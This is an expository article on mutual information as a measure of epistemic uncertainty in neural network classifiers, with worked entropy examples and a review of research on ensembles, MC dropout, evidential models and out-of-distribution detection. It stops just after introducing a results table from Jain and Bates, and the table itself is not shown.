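# Mutual information as a measure of uncertainty where a neural network has little training data

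## Two reasons a classifier can be unsure

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes can be uncertain about an input for two reasons. The classes may overlap, so that the same measurements could come from more than one class. Or the training data may contain few examples like that input. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, is one of the scores researchers use to detect this shortage of data. Ideally, it is low where training examples are plentiful and high where they are sparse.

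More labelled examples can reduce uncertainty caused by scarcity, but not uncertainty caused by overlap. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) acknowledge in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to a system that has to answer immediately. It matters when the system can decline to answer, or when someone can choose which new examples to label (active learning).

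### What a classifier outputs

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. For an input x, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, a classifier with K classes computes one real number z_k per class. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The result is a vector π of class probabilities, all positive and summing to one. The label y is the input's true class. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives high probability to the correct labels of the training examples.

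The standard measure of how undecided such a vector is is its Shannon entropy:

H(π) = −(π_1 log π_1 + … + π_K log π_K)

With two classes and natural logarithms, a 100/0 prediction has entropy 0, a 90/10 prediction has entropy 0.33, and a 50/50 prediction has the maximum entropy, log 2, or about 0.69. With K classes, the maximum is log K, reached when all classes are equally probable. Entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, not on the amount of data behind them.

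### Aleatoric, epistemic and distributional uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty, is the uncertainty about a label that would remain even for someone who knew the true class probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but can look up only the second (*kichwa* means "head").

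Epistemic uncertainty in a classifier is uncertainty about the class probabilities at a given input. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, explains that someone who knew those probabilities exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty there, even if several classes remained possible.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. The second measurement removes the aleatoric uncertainty but increases the epistemic uncertainty, because fitting a model to two measurements takes more data.

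Whether more data can reduce the uncertainty also depends on where the data are collected. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with only two possible inputs, A and B. All training examples are at A, where the labels are fair coin flips. At B, the label equals a hidden bit. A single label at B reveals that bit, while a million more examples at A reveal nothing about it. A useful score for missing data therefore has to be specific to the input.

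Some papers also use the term distributional uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that arises because an input is unlike the training data. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) separate it from both aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about the weights because it signals a need to gather training data from the source of such inputs. They acknowledge that Bayesian work counts it as part of the uncertainty about the model. The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) also separates distributional from epistemic uncertainty. In contrast, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) calls distributional uncertainty a kind of epistemic uncertainty, and *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines epistemic uncertainty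 as all uncertainty that is not aleatoric.

From here on, epistemic uncertainty includes distributional uncertainty, except where a named author separates them. This wider usage is more convenient because labels from the unfamiliar region would reduce the uncertainty, and because there is no sharp boundary between an input in a thinly covered region and one outside the data.

Researchers do not agree on what a measure of epistemic uncertainty should measure. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list several conflicting schools. Some define epistemic uncertainty by how many models are compatible with the data, some by how strongly those models disagree about the output, and some by how far the input lies from the training examples. Mutual information measures the disagreement between models. Its definition does not guarantee that models disagree more where there is less training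 data nearby, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### Why a 50/50 prediction is ambiguous

Suppose a classifier assigns probability one half to each of two classes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two coins to explain the difficulty. One is known to be fair. The other could have any bias from "always tails" to "always heads", all equally plausible. The probability of heads on the next toss is one half for both coins, because the second coin's possible biases average to one half. The entropy is therefore 0.69 for both.

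If the unknown coin lands heads on its first toss, the probability of heads on its next toss rises to two thirds, while the fair coin's probability stays at one half however many times it lands heads.

A classifier's 50/50 prediction doesn't show why the classifier is unsure. The input may lie where two well-sampled classes overlap, or where there is too little training data to guide the prediction. The probabilities are identical in both cases.

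In practice the problem is worse, because a shortage of data does not always produce a 50/50 prediction. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that has learned to distinguish cats from dogs and then receives a picture of a bird. If the bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, the network puts most of the probability on "cat". For a common type of network, the prediction can even become more confident as the input moves further from the training data. The survey also shows a small network for handwritten digits that assigns high probability to wrong digits when the images are rotated. So neither high nor low entropy shows whether training data are missing.

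### Distributions over class probabilities

A single vector π does not show how firmly the data support it. Representing that requires a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible vectors π at one input. For the fair coin, this distribution is a spike at one half, and for the unknown coin it is spread evenly between zero and one.

Bayesian statistics supplies one way to obtain a second-order distribution. It starts with a prior distribution p(θ) over the weights, chosen before training, and uses Bayes' rule to update it with the training data D:

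p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) p(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The result, the posterior, gives more probability to weights that fit the training data well. Each setting of the weights yields its own vector π at the input x, so the posterior over weights induces a second-order distribution there. The settings that still have appreciable probability should give similar vectors where data are plentiful, but where data are sparse they can fit the training set equally well and still give different vectors at x. The usual Bayesian prediction averages all these vectors into one, so we can't tell from it whether they were similar.

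Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of realistic size, so practitioners work with samples. The samples can come from an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately, usually from different random starting points. They can also come from Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), which runs one network many times on the same input while randomly switching off some of its units. Evidential models instead use one network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution in a single pass.

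With three classes, a vector π is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one class, the centre represents a probability of one third for each class, and the midpoint of a side represents a 50/50 split between two classes, with the third excluded. This shape is called a simplex. It is a line segment for two classes and has K − 1 dimensions for K classes. For one input, an ensemble of 50 networks produces a cloud of 50 points on the simplex. A tight cloud at a corner is a confident prediction, a tight cloud away from the corners indicates overlapping classes, and a scattered cloud indicates epistemic uncertainty.

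### The Dirichlet distribution and its counting rule

Evidential classifiers mostly use the Dirichlet distribution, which spreads probability smoothly over the whole triangle. It has one positive concentration parameter α_k per class, and its density at π is proportional to

π_1^(α_1 − 1) × … × π_K^(α_K − 1)

The sum of the parameters, α0, is the total concentration. The mean probability of class k is α_k / α0. When α0 is large, the density has a sharp peak near that mean. When every α_k equals 1, all the exponents are zero, so all class-probability vectors are equally likely. This case is called the flat Dirichlet.

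The parameters can be read as counts. Suppose we start with a Dirichlet prior and observe a label of class j. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by the probability of that label, π_j, which raises the exponent of π_j by one. The result is another Dirichlet, with α_j larger by one and every other parameter unchanged.

The two coins fit this rule, since a coin toss is a two-class problem. The unknown coin starts with parameters (1, 1). After 49 heads and 49 tails, the parameters are (50, 50). The probability of heads has a mean of 0.50 in both cases, but its standard deviation falls from 0.29 to 0.05. A head on the next toss would raise the prediction from 0.50 to 0.67 for the unknown coin, but only to 0.505 after the 98 tosses.

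An evidential network computes the α_k for each input from its weights instead of counting examples. These values are intended to behave like counts of similar training examples, but ordinary classifier training does not ensure this. Malinin and Gales point out that if α_k = exp(z_k), the mean of the Dirichlet is exactly the softmax output. Multiplying every α_k by the same factor does not change that mean. Standard training depends only on the mean, so it leaves α0 undetermined, and evidential models therefore need a special training objective.

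Malinin and Gales want the Dirichlet to have a sharp peak at a corner when the prediction is confident, a sharp peak at the centre when the classes overlap, and a flat density when the input is unfamiliar. A single trained network has no posterior over weights, so the spread of the Dirichlet is used instead. This is partly why authors differ over whether to call that spread distributional or epistemic.

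### Three flowers from the Iris data

In their survey, Ulmer and colleagues compare the approaches on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of three species of iris, *setosa*, *versicolor* and *virginica*. They trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a network with MC dropout from which they drew 50 predictions, and one evidential network. Each network had three layers of 100 hidden units. They plot the flowers by petal length and width and examine the predictions at three test points.

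One point lies where *versicolor* and *virginica* overlap. The evidential network placed all its density between those two species. Most of the ensemble and dropout predictions fell there too, but some were in the centre of the triangle, which would mean that *setosa* was also possible.

Another point lies in a region without data, about equally far from the three clusters. Here the evidential network produced an almost flat density. The ensemble and dropout predictions were more spread out than elsewhere but still favoured *setosa* and *versicolor*, though no nearby flower supported that preference. Networks of the same design may extrapolate in similar ways, in which case their agreement does not show that the data support their prediction.

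The remaining point lies in the gap between *setosa* and *versicolor*, close to a single stray *virginica*. The ensemble and dropout predictions were split between *setosa* and *versicolor*, with slightly more for *setosa*. The evidential network's predictions were concentrated on *versicolor*, with some density towards the other species.

Ulmer and colleagues take the example as a sign of evidential models' potential, and the contrast at the equidistant point is striking. But the evidential network gave a nearly flat density at only one of the two points that lay in gaps. Nobody knows how much spread would have been correct at either, and three points illustrate the idea but hardly test it. Ulmer and colleagues also warn in their survey that ordinary training does not produce the ideal shapes.

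### Out-of-distribution inputs and AUROC

No dataset comes with correct values for epistemic uncertainty, so researchers usually test a score indirectly. They check whether it is higher on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, than on new inputs from the original source. Some inputs are more unfamiliar than others. Gawlikowski and colleagues distinguish a blurred photograph of a dog, which a cat-and-dog network can still partly interpret, from a photograph of a bird, for which the network has no correct label.

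A typical experiment trains a network on one dataset, such as handwritten digits, and takes the OOD inputs from another, such as pictures of clothing. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in the benchmark for their software package *probly*. They report results separately for "near" OOD datasets and "far" ones, such as images of textures.

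The usual summary of the result is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar input. Suppose two OOD inputs have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar inputs have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The OOD input has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one OOD and one familiar input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

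The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it. It also compares only two groups of inputs, so a score that cleanly separates textures from ordinary photographs may still fail to distinguish photographs of a class with a thousand training examples from photographs of a class with ten.

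## What the mutual information measures and why sparse data raise it

A second-order distribution describes a whole cloud of possible predictions. Mutual information turns that cloud into one number, which is zero when the predictions coincide and grows as they spread out. Write π(θ) for the class probabilities that a network with weights θ computes at an input x, and π̄ for the average of these vectors over the posterior. The label-parameter mutual information at x is

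I(y;θ) = H(π̄) − E[H(π(θ))]

where E stands for the average over the posterior. The formula takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions.

Suppose only two settings of the weights fit the training data, and they are equally probable. At one input, one setting predicts 90/10 and the other 10/90. The averaged prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.368. At another input, both settings predict 50/50. The average is again 50/50, but each prediction now also has an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is zero.

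The difference can't be negative, because the entropy of the averaged prediction is never less than the average entropy of the individual predictions. Researchers often rearrange the formula to split the total uncertainty (the entropy of the averaged prediction) into the sum of an aleatoric part (the average entropy) and an epistemic part (the mutual information).

### Disagreement between models, information from a label

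The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one vector of class probabilities, p, lies from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = p_1 log(p_1/q_1) + … + p_K log(p_K/q_K)

Mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from their mean. To see this, put π(θ) for p and π̄ for q, and split each logarithm into log π_k(θ) minus log π̄_k. Averaged over the posterior, the terms with log π_k(θ) add up to −E[H(π(θ))]. In the remaining terms log π̄_k does not depend on θ, so averaging simply replaces π_k(θ) with π̄_k, and the sum is H(π̄). Therefore

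E[KL(π(θ) ‖ π̄)] = H(π̄) − E[H(π(θ))]

In the example, the divergence of 90/10 from 50/50 is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2 = 0.368, and the 10/90 prediction has the same divergence.

The mutual information is also the information we expect one label at x to give about the weights. If the label is class k, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each θ by π_k(θ)/π̄_k, which favours weights that gave class k an above-average probability. The information gained is the KL divergence of the updated posterior from the old one, which is the average of log(π_k(θ)/π̄_k) under the updated posterior. Since the label is still unknown, we average this over the classes, weighting class k by its predicted probability π̄_k. That weight cancels the π̄_k in the denominator of Bayes' rule, leaving the average KL divergence above.

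Before the label is observed, the two settings of the weights are equally probable, so the entropy of the choice between them is 0.693 nats. A label of the first class changes their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats, so the label has provided 0.368 nats of information. Where both settings predict 50/50, observing the label doesn't change their probabilities.

Mutual information is symmetric, so a label gives as much information about the weights as the weights would give about the label. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that researchers use it both to choose examples whose labels would reduce uncertainty about the weights and to quantify uncertainty about the label in a prediction.

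A label y at input x depends on the weights θ only through the class probabilities π(θ). The mutual information I(y;θ) therefore equals I(y;π) whenever the second-order distribution comes from a posterior over weights. Evidential models have no such posterior, so only I(y;π) is available for them.

### From the design of experiments to a measure of uncertainty

The idea predates its use in neural networks. In 1956 the statistician Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, combined Shannon's information theory with a prior distribution over parameters to measure how much an experiment would reveal about them. He was considering experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this idea to define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty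 the available experiments can reduce. For a classifier, the experiment is obtaining one label at x.

*Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (MacKay, 1992) applies Lindley's approach to the choice of training data. It discusses three criteria, which differ in what the new measurement should be informative about. The approach is attractive because nobody has to specify in advance how the trained model will be tested or how serious its mistakes will be. MacKay's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian methods for adaptive models*, covers classification as well as interpolation.

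Using the criterion directly takes a lot of computation, because the entropy of a distribution over all the parameters must be computed and then recomputed for every candidate input and every label it might have. With 1,000 candidates and 10 classes, that means 10,000 updates of the posterior. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) avoid this by using the difference of entropies from the start of this section. It needs only the current posterior and the entropies of a label with a few possible values. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it selects inputs where the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident, conflicting predictions.

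The subtraction matters in active learning. Houlsby and colleagues contrast BALD with a method that uses only the first term, the entropy of the averaged prediction. In classification, that method can keep selecting points to label near the boundary between two classes or in very noisy regions, where the model may already have learned that the labels are unpredictable.

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues presented the same difference as a measure of the epistemic part of a prediction's uncertainty and showed that it equals MacKay's expected reduction in the entropy of the posterior. Their networks predict numbers instead of classes, but the algebra is the same.

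### Counting labels at one input

None of these formulas contains the amount of training data, but its effect can be seen in an example with a single input and two possible classes. The model learns the class probability at that input only by counting the labels observed there. It starts from a flat Dirichlet prior, as with the unknown coin.

Suppose the labels then arrive evenly split between the classes. After n labels both Dirichlet parameters equal a = 1 + n/2. The averaged prediction stays at 50/50, so the total entropy stays at 0.693. The average entropy of the individual predictions is

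1/(a+1) + 1/(a+2) + … + 1/(2a)

With no labels, a = 1 and the sum is 1/2. With eight labels, a = 5 and the sum is 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10, or 0.646. The table gives the results in nats, each rounded separately.

| Labels seen | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information | Probability of a class after one more label of that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.667 |
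| 2 | 0.693 | 0.583 | 0.110 | 0.600 |
| 8 | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.048 | 0.545 |
| 98 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 | 0.505 |

The last column shows why the mutual information falls. When there is no data yet, the first label rules out one extreme (a coin that has landed heads cannot be one that always lands tails) and makes the probabilities near it unlikely. If the label belongs to the first class, the density over π_1, the probability of that class, changes from flat to 2π_1. The KL divergence between these two densities is log 2 − 1/2, the 0.193 in the table. After 98 labels, only probabilities close to one half are still plausible. They all give the next label about the same probability, so that label hardly helps to choose between them.

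The average entropy rises from 0.500 to 0.688 even though the classes overlap just as much as before. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the average entropy is the learner's current best estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, and that this estimate improves with more labels.

In this model, the mutual information depends almost entirely on the number of labels and very little on how they are split between the classes. With eight labels, it is 0.048 if they are evenly split and 0.042 if they all belong to the same class. With 98 labels, the corresponding values are 0.005 and 0.004. The total entropy, in contrast, falls from 0.693 to 0.056 when all 98 labels agree. Once the number of labels n is large, the mutual information is close to 1/(2n), so doubling the data roughly halves it.

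### The same decline in larger models

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that the mutual information falls as 1/n in a much wider class of models. For two classes and a large training set, their result simplifies to an expression that they credit to MacKay:

I(y;θ) ≈ variance of the predicted π_1 at x / (2 π_1 (1 − π_1))

Here π_1 is the true probability of the first class. In the counting model the variance is about π_1(1 − π_1)/n, so the mutual information is again about 1/(2n). Because of the denominator, the same variance gives a higher mutual information when the true probability is close to zero or one. Jain and Bates find this intuitive, because there is a lot left to learn when the prediction for a nearly certain outcome is uncertain.

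The n in their theorem is the size of the whole training set, not the number of examples near x. The locations of the training examples affect the mutual information only through the variance, which depends on how well the training data determine the weights and how sensitive the prediction at x is to those weights. The theorem therefore implies that the mutual information falls at every input as the dataset grows, but not that it is higher in an empty region than in a crowded one.

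The proof also requires that some setting of the weights reproduces the true class probabilities, that the data can identify this setting, and that the prior does not exclude it. Neural networks fail the second condition in at least one harmless way, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. The failure is more serious in Young's problem, where labels at A reveal nothing about the hidden bit at B. If both values of the bit are equally likely, the mutual information at B stays at 0.693 no matter how many examples are collected at A. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. In this problem, a user looking for missing data would want a high value at B.

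### When an empty region gets a low value

The rule "low where data are dense, high where they are sparse" holds in the counting example because of the assumptions that only labels at x affect the belief about x and that the model can represent any true probability.

Decision trees come close to satisfying the first assumption. A tree divides the inputs into rectangular boxes and predicts from the training examples in the same box as x. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2020) calculates the probability of a class as its count in the box plus one, divided by the number of examples in the box plus the number of classes. This is the average prediction of the counting model with a flat prior. But the boxes cover the entire input space, so those at the edge of the data extend outwards without limit. An input far from every training example can fall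 into a box with hundreds of them, and counting within the box would give it a low mutual information.

A neural network uses the same weights for all its predictions instead of dividing the inputs into boxes, so training examples in one place affect predictions everywhere. This sharing lets the network generalise, but it weakens the link between the score and the local amount of data.

An extreme case is a model that assumes the same class probability at every input. If it is trained on 98 evenly split labels at an input A and none at an input B, its mutual information is 0.005 at both. A model with a separate, flat prior for each input would give 0.005 at A and 0.193 at B. Suppose the true probability of the first class at B is one, and ten labels of that class are then added at B. The first model's prediction rises only from 0.500 to 0.545, and its mutual information falls further. This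 decrease is correct under the model's assumptions, but those assumptions are wrong.

A model's rigidity can be less obvious. Suppose a classifier with one input, x, predicts the first class with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θx)), and the training data lie between −1 and 1 and leave θ = 2 and θ = 4 equally probable. At x = 0.5 the predictions are 0.73 and 0.88, and the mutual information is 0.018. At x = 5, far outside the data, both predictions exceed 0.9999 and the mutual information is about 0.00002. The value of θ is still uncertain, but both values give nearly certain predictions at x = 5, so a label there would hardly help distinguish them.

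A prior can also make the mutual information low without any data. If the counting model starts with parameters (50, 50) instead of (1, 1), its mutual information is 0.005 with no labels, the same as it would be after 98 labels from a (1, 1) start. For a network, the prior applies to the weights, and its effect on the predictions is harder to see. Suppose that, at an input far from the data, the prior lets the difference between the two class scores z_1 and z_2 vary around zero with a standard deviation of only 0.2. About two thirds of the plausible networks then predict between 45% and 55% for each class, and the mutual information is again about 0.005. We can't tell from a low value alone whether it reflects evidence or a narrow prior.

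Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021) write in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* that epistemic uncertainty is higher, and takes more data to remove, when a model can represent a larger set of functions and when prior knowledge about them is weaker. They also distinguish uncertainty about which function in the set is best from uncertainty about whether the set contains a good enough function. Mutual information measures only the first, since it compares functions within the set. MacKay had already suspected that relying on a correct set of hypotheses might be the main weakness of such criteria. Wimmer and colleagues count a wrong set as a source of epistemic uncertainty, but note that it is hard to treat formally and that analyses often leave it out.

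Even with a suitable model, the mutual information may not be highest where data are scarcest, because some relationships take more data to learn than others. Depeweg and colleagues found it highest where data were scarcest in one problem but not in another. In the first, a simple problem, they drew 750 inputs from three clusters and made the noise strongest in the middle one. The mutual information was highest in the gaps between the clusters, as intended, but the total entropy did not distinguish these gaps. In the second, they trained a network on 7,500 movements in a simulated two-dimensional system. Data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but the mutual information peaked in the top right. Movements near the top are harder to learn because the moving point returns to the bottom when it crosses the upper edge, whereas it bounces off the lower edge.

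That peak was in a useful place for choosing new data. After 150 rounds of data collection in the simulated system, selecting by mutual information gave an average test log-likelihood (a measure of predictive accuracy, where higher is better) of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for total entropy. But a user who relied on the score to find where training examples were missing would have looked in the wrong place.

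## Estimating it from many sampled networks

Since the exact posterior is out of reach, practitioners estimate the mutual information from M sampled networks in four steps:

1. Obtain M settings of the weights, θ_1 to θ_M.
2. Run each network on the input x and record its class probabilities π(θ_m).
3. Average the M vectors and compute the entropy of that average.
4. Compute the entropy of each vector separately, average these entropies, and subtract the result from the entropy in step 3.

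With two networks, the estimate is the same calculation as in the previous section. It gave 0.368 nats for predictions of 90/10 and 10/90, and zero for two 50/50 predictions. The largest possible value for two networks is log 2, or 0.693 nats, when one predicts 100/0 and the other 0/100.

The estimate from M networks cannot exceed log M. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes the estimate as the mutual information between the label and the index of a randomly chosen network. The index has an entropy of log M, and the label cannot provide more information about it than that. Five networks therefore never give an estimate above 1.61 nats, even for a task with 1,000 classes, where the exact value could in principle reach log 1000, or 6.91 nats.

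Small samples also give estimates that are too low on average. For the unknown coin, the exact mutual information is 0.193, but estimates from two randomly drawn biases average 0.102. When the predictions lie close together, the average estimate with M networks is about (1 − 1/M) times the exact value, or about 90% of it with ten networks. This factor is the same for every input, so it hardly affects the ranking.

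### Three sources of samples and their cost

A deep ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and run as one network. Osband, Wen and colleagues note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) that practical ensembles often have ten or fewer members for this reason. MC dropout trains only one network but still runs it M times per input. Ray used 20 passes in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), and Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed used 50 in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026).

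The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the trained weights, wide in directions where changing the weights barely worsens the fit and narrow in the others. Researchers often apply it to the last layer only, so the earlier layers run once per input and only the small final computation repeats for each sample.

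*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) cites evidence that methods such as MC dropout tend to produce variations on one solution for the weights, while ensemble members often reach several distinct ones. The choice of method can therefore affect the estimate, which measures only disagreement among the sampled networks.

### Predictions far from the data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the class scores are linear functions of the input. Ulmer and Cinà showed that when one feature of an input grows without limit, the input eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two scores change at exactly the same rate, one class ends up with nearly all the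 probability.

Once all the sampled networks have reached this stage, their individual entropies are close to zero, and the mutual information is the entropy of the networks' split between classes. If ten networks all favour the same class, it is zero. If nine favour one class and one favours another, it is 0.325, and an even split between two classes gives 0.693. Moving the input further away does not change the mutual information.

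Ulmer and Cinà proved that the mutual information settles at a fixed value in this way, provided that changing the feature affects every class score in every sampled network. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but it does not show that the fixed value is low. A fixed value above those near the training data would still mark a distant input as unfamiliar. Ulmer and Cinà nevertheless take the theorem as a reason why these uncertainty scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs.

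Whether the constant is high depends on how differently the networks extrapolate. Ulmer and Cinà plotted the mutual information for a standard test problem in which two classes form interlocking crescents, and it was lowest around the training data, as intended. With MC dropout, large regions of constant uncertainty extended away from the crescents. These regions were less apparent with an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. In the Iris example from Ulmer and colleagues, the 50 ensemble members did not differ enough, and they all favoured the same two species at a point far from all three clusters.

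Networks can also agree because none of them has learned the features that make an input unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. In its last hidden layer, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', since nothing in the task required telling the two apart. A detector based on distances between these features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Sampling the weights of the last layer would not help, because a dog and a cat with identical features get identical predictions from every sample, and so the same mutual information.

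### Too little disagreement with little data

A small training set should leave many different networks plausible, and a larger network should be able to fit the same data in more ways. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) therefore expected the average mutual information on test images to fall with more training data and rise with network size, but they found exceptions to both.

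They first trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, a common design for images, on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The mutual information rose as they added training images up to 1,000, then fell as they added more. With very small training sets, it was about the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images, so it was of little use for detecting errors.

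Fellaji and Pennerath then varied both the size of the training set and the width of simpler networks with two hidden layers, using ensembles of ten networks and MC dropout with 30 passes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more data lowered the mutual information as expected, but so did widening the network. On CIFAR-10, the mutual information was low for wide networks with few training images, where they had expected a peak. They call this depression the "epistemic uncertainty hole". The wide networks were at least as accurate as the narrow ones.

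The hole affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Wide networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images had lower average mutual information on photographs of house numbers than on new CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC fell below 50%. The same reversal occurred for small networks trained on a lot of data. Detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data.

Fellaji and Pennerath do not identify the cause, but their training procedure may have contributed. They trained every network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through its training set, so a network trained on a few hundred images had far fewer weight updates than one trained on tens of thousands. If networks with so few updates stay close to the nearly even predictions they started with, their predictions will be similar even though they have learned little. The mutual information is then low for the same reason as under the narrow prior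 in the previous section.

Kirsch repeated the MNIST experiment and again found that mutual information fell as the networks widened. In ensembles of ten networks, it fell on ordinary digits, deliberately ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. The AUROC for separating clothing from digits rose slightly, so the smaller scores still ranked clothing above digits at least as well. But if a user refers every input above a fixed score to a human, a threshold chosen for a narrow network would let more unfamiliar inputs through with a wide one.

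Kirsch's proposed explanation is that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. Suppose four networks predict 90/10, 10/90, 90/10 and 10/90. Their mutual information is 0.368. If we average them in two pairs, each with one 90/10 network and one 10/90 network, both pairs predict 50/50 and the mutual information computed from the pairs is zero. The networks within each pair still disagree, but the estimate now measures only disagreement between pairs.

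To test the effect with real ensembles, Kirsch took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in sizes ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on photographs of house numbers fell, and the AUROC slowly declined. Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide MNIST network by selecting different subsets of its weights. Their mutual information came close to that of a full ensemble of wide networks. This fits the idea of a hidden ensemble, but Kirsch acknowledges that it doesn't prove that averaging causes the decline in wide networks.

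### What happens as the training set grows

Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity of the input are different things, even when the uncertainty is estimated perfectly. With unlimited training data, the posterior contracts to a single setting of the weights. All the sampled networks are then identical, so the mutual information is zero at every input, including inputs from sources that the training data never covered. Low epistemic uncertainty therefore doesn't imply that an input is familiar.

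They illustrate the argument with a last-layer Laplace approximation. They took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a final linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, using training sets of increasing size. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching that of a single network with the most probable weights.

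This experiment is only indirect evidence about mutual information, because Li and colleagues map a different score, the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. Contraction affects the two scores differently. Once the sampled networks agree, their averaged prediction is the same as a single network's, so sampling no longer helps. The mutual information also shrinks, but by the theorem of Jain and Bates in the previous section, it is close to c(x)/n for large n, where n is the size of the training set and c(x) depends on the input but not on n. Ten times as much data therefore divides the score by about ten at every input, which leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. Contraction alone should then not reduce the AUROC of the mutual information, at least under the theorem's conditions.

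The posterior also does not always contract to a single setting of the weights. In Young's problem with a hidden bit, no amount of data at input A reduces the mutual information at input B. The argument applies where the training data eventually determine every weight that matters, as they can for a single linear layer on fixed features. The objection still shows that a low value does not by itself mean that an input is familiar.

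### Random seeds and resampled data

The members of a deep ensemble are trained on the same data and differ only in random choices made during training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. It isn't obvious why their disagreement should approximate a quantity defined using the Bayesian posterior.

Jain and Bates take a frequentist approach. They treat the true weights as fixed and ask how much the trained model would change if the training data were drawn again. They simulate new draws with a bootstrap, retraining the network many times on the existing examples, each time giving the examples random importance values drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution. They then apply the usual subtraction to the resulting predictions. Under the conditions of their earlier theorem, they proved that the ratio of the exact mutual information to this bootstrap estimate approaches one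 as the training set grows.

For neural networks, Jain and Bates also repeated the training with different random seeds on each reweighted dataset. The bootstrap estimate then splits into a resampling part, which is the disagreement between datasets after averaging over seeds, and a seed part, which is the average disagreement between seeds on the same dataset. An ordinary ensemble has no resampling part, so they compared it with the seed part. For CIFAR-10 this took 110 trained networks, ten for the ordinary ensemble and ten for each of ten reweighted datasets.

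The table shows their results on four tasks. The first two numeric columns give the slope of the best-fitting line across test inputs, so a value of 0.21 means the resampling part was typically about a fifth of the seed part. The last column gives the rank correlation between the ordinary ensemble's score and the seed part, where 1 means an identical order.

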